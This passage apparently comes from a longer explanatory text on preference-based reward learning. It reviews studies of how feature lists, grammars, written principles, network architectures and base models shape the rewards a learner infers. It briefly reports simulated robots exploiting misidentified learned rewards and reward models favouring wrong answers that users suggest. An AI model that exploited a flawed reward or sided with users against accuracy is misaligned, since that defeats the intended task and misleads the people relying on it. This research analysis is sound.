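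In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict reward from a list of features, using 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements. They then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
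|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In most training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it. High accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal either fault, because those comparisons involved the same kinds of movement as the training data.

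Tien and colleagues also changed the list of features while drawing the comparisons from the same source, which is close to the direct test.

- They removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removal didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was one that really mattered.
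- They hid the features that recorded what happened to the food. The feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The network gave more weight to an irrelevant joint angle and to one component of the spoon's distance from the mouth, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the missing features had damaged the learned reward and not the robot's ability to feed someone.
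- They added a feature called "scratched" to the itch task. The existing features already contained all the information needed to work it out, but the network had failed to do so even with more data and more capacity. With the new feature, performance rose sharply.

The last result is the most relevant to description languages, because the new feature added no information about the task and only gave a short name to something that had been complicated to express. With the original list, however, the reward learned for a simulated running robot was roughly right once the network had 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature already on the list.

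*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats these failures as a form of causal confusion, in which a model depends on accidental correlations in its training data. Language models can now write the features. In ELEMENTAL, a vision-language model writes feature functions, and inverse reinforcement learning then fits a reward to them. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), rewards written as code are easier to inspect and change, but much of the difficulty moves to designing the features, and the reward can still be wrong if the available variables miss something important.

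### Writing a grammar of goals

A weighted sum of features can't easily express a goal like "bounce the ball off the wall and into the bin", where the order of events matters. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) represent such goals as short programs that read a record of what a player did and return a score. They collected 98 games by asking people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game.

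The researchers translated each game by hand into a formal language based on one for automated planning. Every program has a section describing what the player should do and another for scoring, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. The language's basic terms include relations such as "in", "on" and "agent holds", and operators for time such as "once" and "then". People often reused the same structures. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, though half of the 126 structures appeared only once.

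That reuse depends partly on how the researchers wrote the language. In the paper's earlier version, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) describe alternating between translating games and revising the grammar to fit them. They acknowledge that the translations may be somewhat arbitrary, and they left out games that needed too much interpretation.

To learn what makes a game seem human, Davidson and colleagues described each program by 89 features, such as its size and whether any part was redundant. They gave it the score

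f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is the list of features and θ their weights. They fitted the weights so that people's games scored higher than copies in which a random part of the program had been replaced. A search then looked for varied programs with high scores. In ratings by 100 other people, generated games of the same broad types as people's own did about as well as the originals. Games of types that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower than people's games on a five-point scale of how human they seemed.

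A grammar can also supply a simplicity prior without these features. If each rule has a probability, a goal's length in bits is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities of the rules that build it. Davidson and colleagues generated games from such a grammar alone, and the results were much worse. The grammar could express people's goals, but its probabilities poorly predicted which goals people would choose. The scoring system had no explicit penalty for length, and the researchers leave open whether adding one would produce more humanlike goals. They did not compare different grammars on the same games.

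*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar language to infer goals, whereas that study is about inventing them. People invented 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball, and recorded attempts at each one. A program calculated the score for every combination of power and angle under each candidate goal, and the learner converted these scores into probabilities of choosing each shot. It then picked the goal that made the recorded shots most likely. With two to eight candidates, it did substantially better than chance.

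The learner gave every candidate the same prior probability, so the length of a goal's program made no difference. The grammar only limited which goals the researchers could write down. They did not vary the grammar either, but they suggest learning a prior from the collected goals in future work, which would make the choice of grammar matter more. If a designer fitted rule probabilities to games in which half the rules are "get X" and one in 64 is "avoid X", getting cake would take 1 bit to express and avoiding it would take 6. The learner would then start with odds of 32 to 1 against avoiding cake, which is the goal behind Anna's diet.

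### Compressing preferences into written principles

Another approach uses ordinary English as the description language. *Constitutional AI* trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process by looking for a short list that explains choices people have already made:

choose the list c of at most n principles that maximises agreement(people's choices, choices of model M given c)

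A language model proposes principles that might explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one at random from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and selects the best. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) replaces the random pick with a language model's summary of several principles from each group.

The model M that applies the principles plays much the same role as a reference machine, because the same text can produce different choices with a different model. Findeis and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which they had reversed every human choice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 per cent with principles it had generated. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same data and principles, so the difference came from the model.

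Findeis and colleagues also warn that several lists may explain the same choices equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran the method on PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini. The resulting lists predicted 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of unseen choices, but their content differed greatly. DeepSeek's principles emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured inviting further discussion and giving practical advice.

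In this experiment, changing the language while keeping the data fixed changed the explanation of people's preferences. Clifford and colleagues chose the example because the two lists had closely matched accuracy, so it can't show how often this happens. The lists may also make different predictions despite their similar accuracy. Each gets about a third of the choices wrong, so they could disagree on up to two thirds of them, and more data might still show that one list is better.

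Even a fixed list of principles can be interpreted in different ways. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent when the same model judged twice. The list also doesn't specify how to combine the principles. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's overall judgement with a simple majority vote of the principles, and the two matched on 73 per cent of choices. Rewriting the principles to be clearer raised this to 78 per cent.

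They also prove that the simplicity of a combining rule depends on how one writes it. A majority vote is short in a language that can count, but long as a decision tree, which asks about one principle at a time until it reaches an answer at a "leaf". Suppose there are d principles, with d odd, and each votes yes or no. A leaf that answers yes must have checked at least (d + 1)/2 yes votes, so it covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the possible vote patterns. A yes majority occurs in 2^(d−1) patterns, so the tree needs at least

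2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

leaves. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A priority rule, which follows the highest-ranked principle that applies, needs only 59 leaves, even if principles may abstain.

A learner restricted to small trees should therefore favour priority rules. The results with the clearer principles fit this expectation. The learned trees agreed with a priority rule on 95.5 per cent of choices and with a majority vote on 83.7 per cent, although the principles' votes were the same in each case. If the principles concerned Anna's lunches, small trees would tend to represent her as having one overriding concern, while a language that can count votes could represent her as balancing several.

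### Learning people's biases along with their rewards

A designer also chooses which planners the learner can consider. In their donut-shop study, Evans and colleagues added time-inconsistent planners while keeping the outings the same, and the inferred preference moved from donuts to the cafe. This is the clearest case of a hand-written language reversing an inferred preference, although the diner was simulated and the new inference was far from certain. The learner could also infer only the kinds of bias that the researchers had written into it.

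Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from demonstrations instead of specifying human biases by hand. They used a differentiable planner, whose settings can be adjusted in small steps like a neural network's. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with knowledge of common human biases.

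Knowing about a bias can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can approach one of two rewards by passing near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior gives the learner no information about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one is larger. The learner can use this behavior only if its planners include optimism. Otherwise it may infer that the person doesn't mind falling into the hole. The example compares different people, so it doesn't hold the data fixed.

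More recently, Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered broader classes of planner, studying people who are still learning how to get what they want. In one version, they assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, they assume that the person's behaviour approaches noisy rationality. For each assumption, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring rewards and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. They don't compare what a learner would infer from the same observations under different planner classes.

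## How a neural network's architecture decides what is simple

Many reward learners use a neural network instead of hand-written features or a grammar. The network takes in a description or picture of each option and returns a score. The designer chooses the network's architecture, meaning how many neurons it has, how they connect and what each one computes. This architecture serves as the description language.

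A single neuron is enough to show how a network's architecture determines what is simple. Suppose the neuron predicts whether Anna takes a dish from two features, sweet and fresh, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts that she takes the dish if the sum is positive. Both weights are drawn at random, uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Prediction | Share of random weights | Length in bits |
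|---|---|---|
| She takes anything sweet or fresh | 1/4 | 2 |
| She takes nothing | 1/4 | 2 |
| She takes anything sweet | 1/8 | 3 |
| She takes sweet dishes unless they are fresh | 1/8 | 3 |
| She takes only dishes that are both sweet and fresh | 0 | No description |

The third and fourth rules with sweet and fresh exchanged make up the remaining quarter. The last column is −log₂ of the share, the length at which a simplicity prior would give the rule that same share. No pair of weights produces the last rule, because a sweet, fresh dish has a positive sum only if at least one weight is positive, and a dish with only that weight's feature would then have a positive sum too. Adding a third weight that counts for every dish would make the rule possible and change the other lengths.

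### Simple functions turn up more often

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran this count on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one output. The neurons were ReLUs, which output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

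Valle Pérez and colleagues tried ten billion random settings of a network's weights and found that some functions appeared again and again. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never have appeared twice. They estimate, by extending the curve they observed, that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They also wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and found that all the common functions compressed well. Probability was also correlated with the size of the shortest logical formula for the function, so the result doesn't depend on one measure of complexity.

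The theory behind this comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, which covers any fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. A short program that already contains the architecture can try every setting and list each function f with its probability P(f). A standard code then gives f a name about −log₂ P(f) bits long, so

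K(f | network) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + constant

Here K(f | network) is the length of the shortest program for f when the architecture comes free. A frequent function therefore has a short description. To get a formula they can test, Dingle and colleagues replace this quantity with an ordinary estimate of complexity and rearrange:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b)

| Term | Meaning | Depends on the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
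| P(f) | Probability that random weights produce f | Yes |
| K(f) | Complexity of f, estimated with a compression method | No |
| a | How fast the limit falls with each bit of complexity, usually within a factor of ten of 1 | Yes, but not on f |
| b | A shift of the whole limit up or down, zero by default | Yes, but not on f |

Ten extra bits lower the limit by a factor of 1,024 if a is 1, and by a factor of 32 if a is 0.5.

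The architecture also matters in the step from K(f | network) to K(f). The two differ by at most about the length of the architecture's description. This length acts as a translation constant and may exceed the difference in complexity between two candidate reward functions. The bound on a function's probability is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. It explains why many networks favour simple functions in general, but not which of two fairly simple features a particular network will use.

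### Training largely keeps the bias

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce errors, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the training data. These frequencies correlated closely with the Bayesian posterior, which takes P(f) as the prior and keeps only the functions that fit. Training therefore arrives at each of these functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce it.

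Early experiments could not change the strength of networks' bias toward simple functions, so some other property might have explained the networks' success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing σ, the spread of the starting weights. Their networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and used the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A larger σ weakens the bias in these networks but makes almost no difference in networks with ReLUs.

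Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly. Across 1,000 random starts, networks with σ = 1 most often found a function simpler than the true one, while networks with σ = 8 typically found one more complex. When the true function was simple, the σ = 8 networks also made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the σ = 1 networks did. In a version with 100 training inputs, every solution among 10,000 samples at σ = 1 had a complexity of at most about 70, while every solution among those at σ = 8 had a complexity of at least that.

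Both networks favour simple functions. Even at σ = 8, the simplest ones are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and at σ = 8 the probability of each one falls too slowly to offset that growth. At σ = 1, P(f) is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so the fall in probability cancels the growth in number. Mingard and colleagues argue that this strength of bias, together with structure in real data, is a key to the success of deep networks. Larger starting weights also reduced accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, though these systems were too big for the full Bayesian calculation.

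### Different components, different biases

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues studied which parts of a network create the bias. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points and measured how complex the resulting functions were.

| Makes functions simpler | No effect | Makes functions more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of neurons per layer | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
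| Small weights | Size of the constant terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling the signals in each layer) | | More layers |
| Residual connections (letting signals bypass a layer) | | Multiplying signals together |

The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. ReLU networks stay simple at any depth and weight size, while tanh networks become much more complex as either grows. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, produced simple sequences with random weights, and changing their components also changed how simple those sequences were.

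A single complexity score misses some differences between networks, such as the visibly different patterns that ReLU and tanh networks produce. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) reports an extreme case in simulated quantum networks that differed only in how they encoded their inputs. One encoding gave no bias. Another favoured functions that nearly always return the same answer, but it also favoured parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), which compression methods rate as complex. A third favoured compressible functions but could not express parity.

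In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better biases by learning the activation function. They represented the function as a curve through about 50 points. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, a search that began at ReLU ended close to functions already in common use. For predicting numbers and for many of the 16 tabular datasets, the search found irregular curves that helped networks learn more complex functions and predict better. On 22 arithmetic tasks, one shared curve reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

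One test by Teney and colleagues resembles preference inference. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. On test images where only the photograph was informative, the ReLU network did no better than chance, so it had learned to use only the digit. They then learned two other activation functions, one that shifted the network towards the digit and one that shifted it towards the photograph. The shift towards the photograph was incomplete, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

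The activation function that favoured photographs came from a search on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The architecture therefore contained information about which feature mattered before the final training began. Armstrong and Mindermann's rigged language, which gives the intended pair the code "0", likewise has the intended answer built in.

### What changes as data grow

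More data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest two-part message that describes the labels:

total length = L(p) + N × (average bits per label using p)

L(p) is the length of the predictor p, and N is the number of training examples. A longer predictor that saves d bits per example gives the shorter message once

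N > (L of the longer predictor − L of the shorter one) / d

They tested this on images of coloured digits, asking networks to say whether the digit was above or below 5. With few examples, the networks relied on colour, a simple but unreliable clue, then switched to the digit's shape as the number of examples grew. In other runs the images carried watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but required the network to memorise many patterns. These networks used shape first, then switched with more data to the watermarks, which would mislead them in new settings. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

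Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by adding up the extra prediction errors that a network makes while it is still learning p. A simple predictor is one that a given network learns from few examples, so L(p) depends on the network. Two architectures can therefore switch features at different points on the same data, and earlier training can make a network switch sooner by lowering L(p) for a complex predictor.

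### Two networks learn Anna's reward

Suppose Anna compares pairs of dishes, and the dish she picks always has both fewer calories and a smaller portion. Two networks learn reward functions that predict her choices. The lengths below are invented.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "she wants smaller portions" | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Length of "she wants fewer calories" | 30 bits | 20 bits |
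| Odds after training | 1,024 to 1 for portions | 1,024 to 1 for calories |
| Choice between a small cheesecake and a large salad | Cheesecake | Salad |

Both networks fit every comparison, so accuracy on similar comparisons won't show which one is wrong. Suppose Anna cares about calories, and the designer adds some comparisons in which the dish with fewer calories is the larger one. If the portion rule then takes 0.05 more bits per comparison on average, the first network should switch after 10/0.05 = 200 comparisons. The second uses the right rule from the start. Without comparisons that separate the two features, switching saves no bits, so the first network never switches.

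None of the experiments above trained a reward model, so this example extrapolates from classification. The step is fairly small, because a network that learns from comparisons is classifying which of two options someone prefers. Tien and colleagues' robots also learned rewards from misleading features, but those experiments varied the list of features, not the architecture.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to reward models. First, a reward model gives each option a number, and Teney and colleagues found ReLU less suitable for predicting numbers than for predicting classes, even from the same images. Second, reward models for language usually start from a pretrained model, so the functions that random weights favour are only an indirect guide to what they learn. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that arise during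 training, beyond the initial preference for simplicity.

### Whether large networks converge

The choice of architecture might matter less if large networks of different designs end up with similar representations, the lists of numbers they use to encode an image or a sentence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the platonic representation hypothesis. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives simplicity bias as one possible cause. Another is that few representations work well for many tasks at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

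Part of that evidence depended on how researchers measured similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the matching between images and texts many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts. After the correction, the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models place the same items close together.

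Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The study found the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement also rose with model size, so convergence extends beyond close neighbours. But the agreement fell when linked items also had to be about equally far apart in both models. A fairly loose version of this requirement left 35 to 39 per cent of the agreement, and a stricter one left less than 6 per cent. The rise with model size also flattened.

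How far apart a network places dishes is likely to affect the reward it learns. A reward model typically ends with a weighted sum of its internal numbers, and a feature that spreads dishes far apart needs only a small weight, as price did when Anna's canteen recorded it in cents. Two networks could agree on which dishes are alike but space them differently by calories and by portion size, and so learn different rewards from the same comparisons. Neither study tested this. The language models in both studies come from families released by 2023, and stronger models may agree more closely.

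Even if networks converge on the same answer, it may be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating similar representations as evidence of a single underlying reality, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. If all large networks learned portion size more easily than calories, they would all infer the same wrong reward from Anna's comparisons and order the cheesecake.

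## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model usually starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, called its base model. Several base models are freely available, so researchers can train reward models from different ones on the same human comparisons and check whether they learn the same values. This is the closest thing to a direct test, using real human preferences, of how the description language affects what is learned.

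### From comparisons to scores

A language model's last layer gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, engineers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes. The network then takes in a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, training adjusts the weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives as

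loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people choose y⁺. This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the model gives it a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless if a program only has to pick the best answer. A more serious problem is that the comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible answers. For the rest, the model's extrapolation is "learned rather than observed", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so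 the base model can influence the scores more.

### Love and freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama-based model to forms of "freedom".

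The study also examined why some pairs of reward models ranked tokens more alike than others. Sharing a base model alone accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance. When the analysis also included the developer, the model's size and its rank on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often reward models pick the better answer, benchmark rank absorbed most of that effect. Its weight was 0.69, against 0.05 for the base model, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Ten models are too few to separate the influence of base model from that of benchmark rank well. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked above all the others on the benchmark, and the fourth ranked last.

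*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up study, used 54 prompts and 263 words from lists compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The researchers ranked the words by the score each of the ten models gave them on each prompt. On the 27 prompts that asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

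On the other 27 prompts, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This makes it unlikely that the models score certain words highly whatever the question. A second set of lists, covering moral concerns, gave a less clear result. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

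The difference between the families is also one of degree, because both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

### Training on identical comparisons

The ten public models differ in developer, size and training data as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. One dataset, Skywork, has about 77,000 comparisons, and the researchers took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another, Unified Feedback.

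The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps while training the two reward models on Skywork. The gap between the models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words like "choice" and fell for communion words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy". The comparisons therefore contained some information about these values, which drew the two models together. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

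| Base models | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains, but more data helps |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, in separately trained models | More than 630,000 | Large |

Christian and colleagues conclude that it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. When the researchers trained a Qwen-based reward model on Skywork, its gap with the others didn't narrow and may have widened.

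The last row is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues had trained those models with a different method. It keeps the layer that predicts words and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write. This regularisation may hold a reward model close to its base model. Christian and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause of the gap but didn't test it, so the row doesn't show that the gap would remain after 630,000 comparisons in ordinary training.

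The researchers' own runs also have limits. Each run went through its data twice, so runs on the largest sample had about eight times as many training steps as runs on the smallest. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing early. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence. The training curves come from a single prompt, and the results show only one model for each base model and dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. All three base models date from 2024 and have only two or three billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently.

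### Tracing the gap to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be visible in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama and Gemma gave each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer to their prompts. The same pattern appeared, including the reversal for the worst thing, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial learning from text.

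The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward function. When developers tune a language model to earn a reward r, they usually penalise it for moving far from its starting point. The best solution to that problem gives each answer the probability

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

where β sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. Rearranging this gives

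r(x, y) = (1/β) × log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

The formula works for any two language models, even if neither was derived from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

In practice, the logarithm exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

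score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Suppose "love" has a probability of 0.5 in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama. Its score is 0.3 × log(0.1/0.5), or about −0.48. A stray symbol whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero.

The vocabularies of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B share 85,517 tokens. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, but larger models do not necessarily have stronger values, because the score also rises when a model puts more of its probability on its most likely answer.

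The reward models thus differ in the same direction as the base models, even though the layer that produces the reward is new. How the difference passes through the rest of the network is still unknown.

### Other values and longer answers

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in the language models that developers train with human feedback. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The language model learns how many stars the speaker would privately give the cake, and picks what the speaker would say from eight options. The researchers fitted the choices with a model of polite speech from psychology:

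utility = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × the impression the speaker makes

Qwen and Llama models were trained on two feedback datasets with two methods, making eight combinations. Under both datasets and both methods, Qwen put more weight than Llama on informativeness and less on the speaker's impression. The dataset that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two base models did not converge.

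The exception was another parameter, which describes how far the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. Under PPO, which trains a language model on a reward model's scores, this parameter reached about 0.7 in all four combinations. All four used the same reward model, which may explain the agreement. That reward model was based on Llama, so its scores may have carried some of Llama's values into Qwen.

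*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on reward models, using answers longer than one word. It compares two models produced by the same training process, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, each with about eight billion parameters. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the Llama-based model favoured the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time and the Qwen-based model 24 per cent. A third model, also based on Llama but from another developer, did so 58 per cent of the time. On this measure, changing the training process made more difference than changing the base model.

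### Whether pretraining is language or evidence

Pretraining could be part of the description language, because it makes some reward functions easier to learn than others before the first comparison arrives. But the text used in pretraining is full of what people say about their wants, so it is also evidence. By Rathmanner and Hutter's prefixing argument, a learner should place such background knowledge before its new data. In an idealised Bayesian learner, the contributions add up:

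final log odds = initial bias + evidence from pretraining + evidence from comparisons

The initial bias comes from the architecture and the random starting weights. The base model's weights already combine the first two terms before reward model training begins, and the comparisons can't separate them.

Some of what reward models inherit from their base models is accidental. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common source. They trained reward models from each copy. The largest reward models were similarly accurate on new comparisons of summaries (71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same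 copy agreed more often. The pretraining samples did not differ systematically in their evidence about people, so the extra disagreement between copies must come from chance in pretraining.

The difference between Llama and Gemma can't be an accident of that kind, because it appears across many sizes and several versions. Their developers used different text, architectures and vocabularies. If Llama's text happened to include more writing by people who value independence, its lean towards agency would reflect those people's values, but could still misrepresent the people who will use the reward model. Both models could accurately reflect the writers they learned from, but because they differ, at least one must misrepresent any given group of users.

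Other inherited tendencies look more like bias. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to score common words higher, even after controlling for how positive each word was. This held in eight of the ten reward models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, although a word's frequency is a poor reason to think it is the right answer.

They also compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website for ranking things, people and concepts. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The models therefore share something that these visitors don't. This may be a bias, but the difference could also arise because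 the visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to find where a bias enters, by tuning different base models on the same instruction data and checking whether the bias depends on the data or the base model. Even a clear result would not show whether people hold the preferences a model inherits. To test that, researchers would have to compare each base model's predictions with the choices of the people it is supposed to represent.

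### What one-word answers and benchmarks can miss

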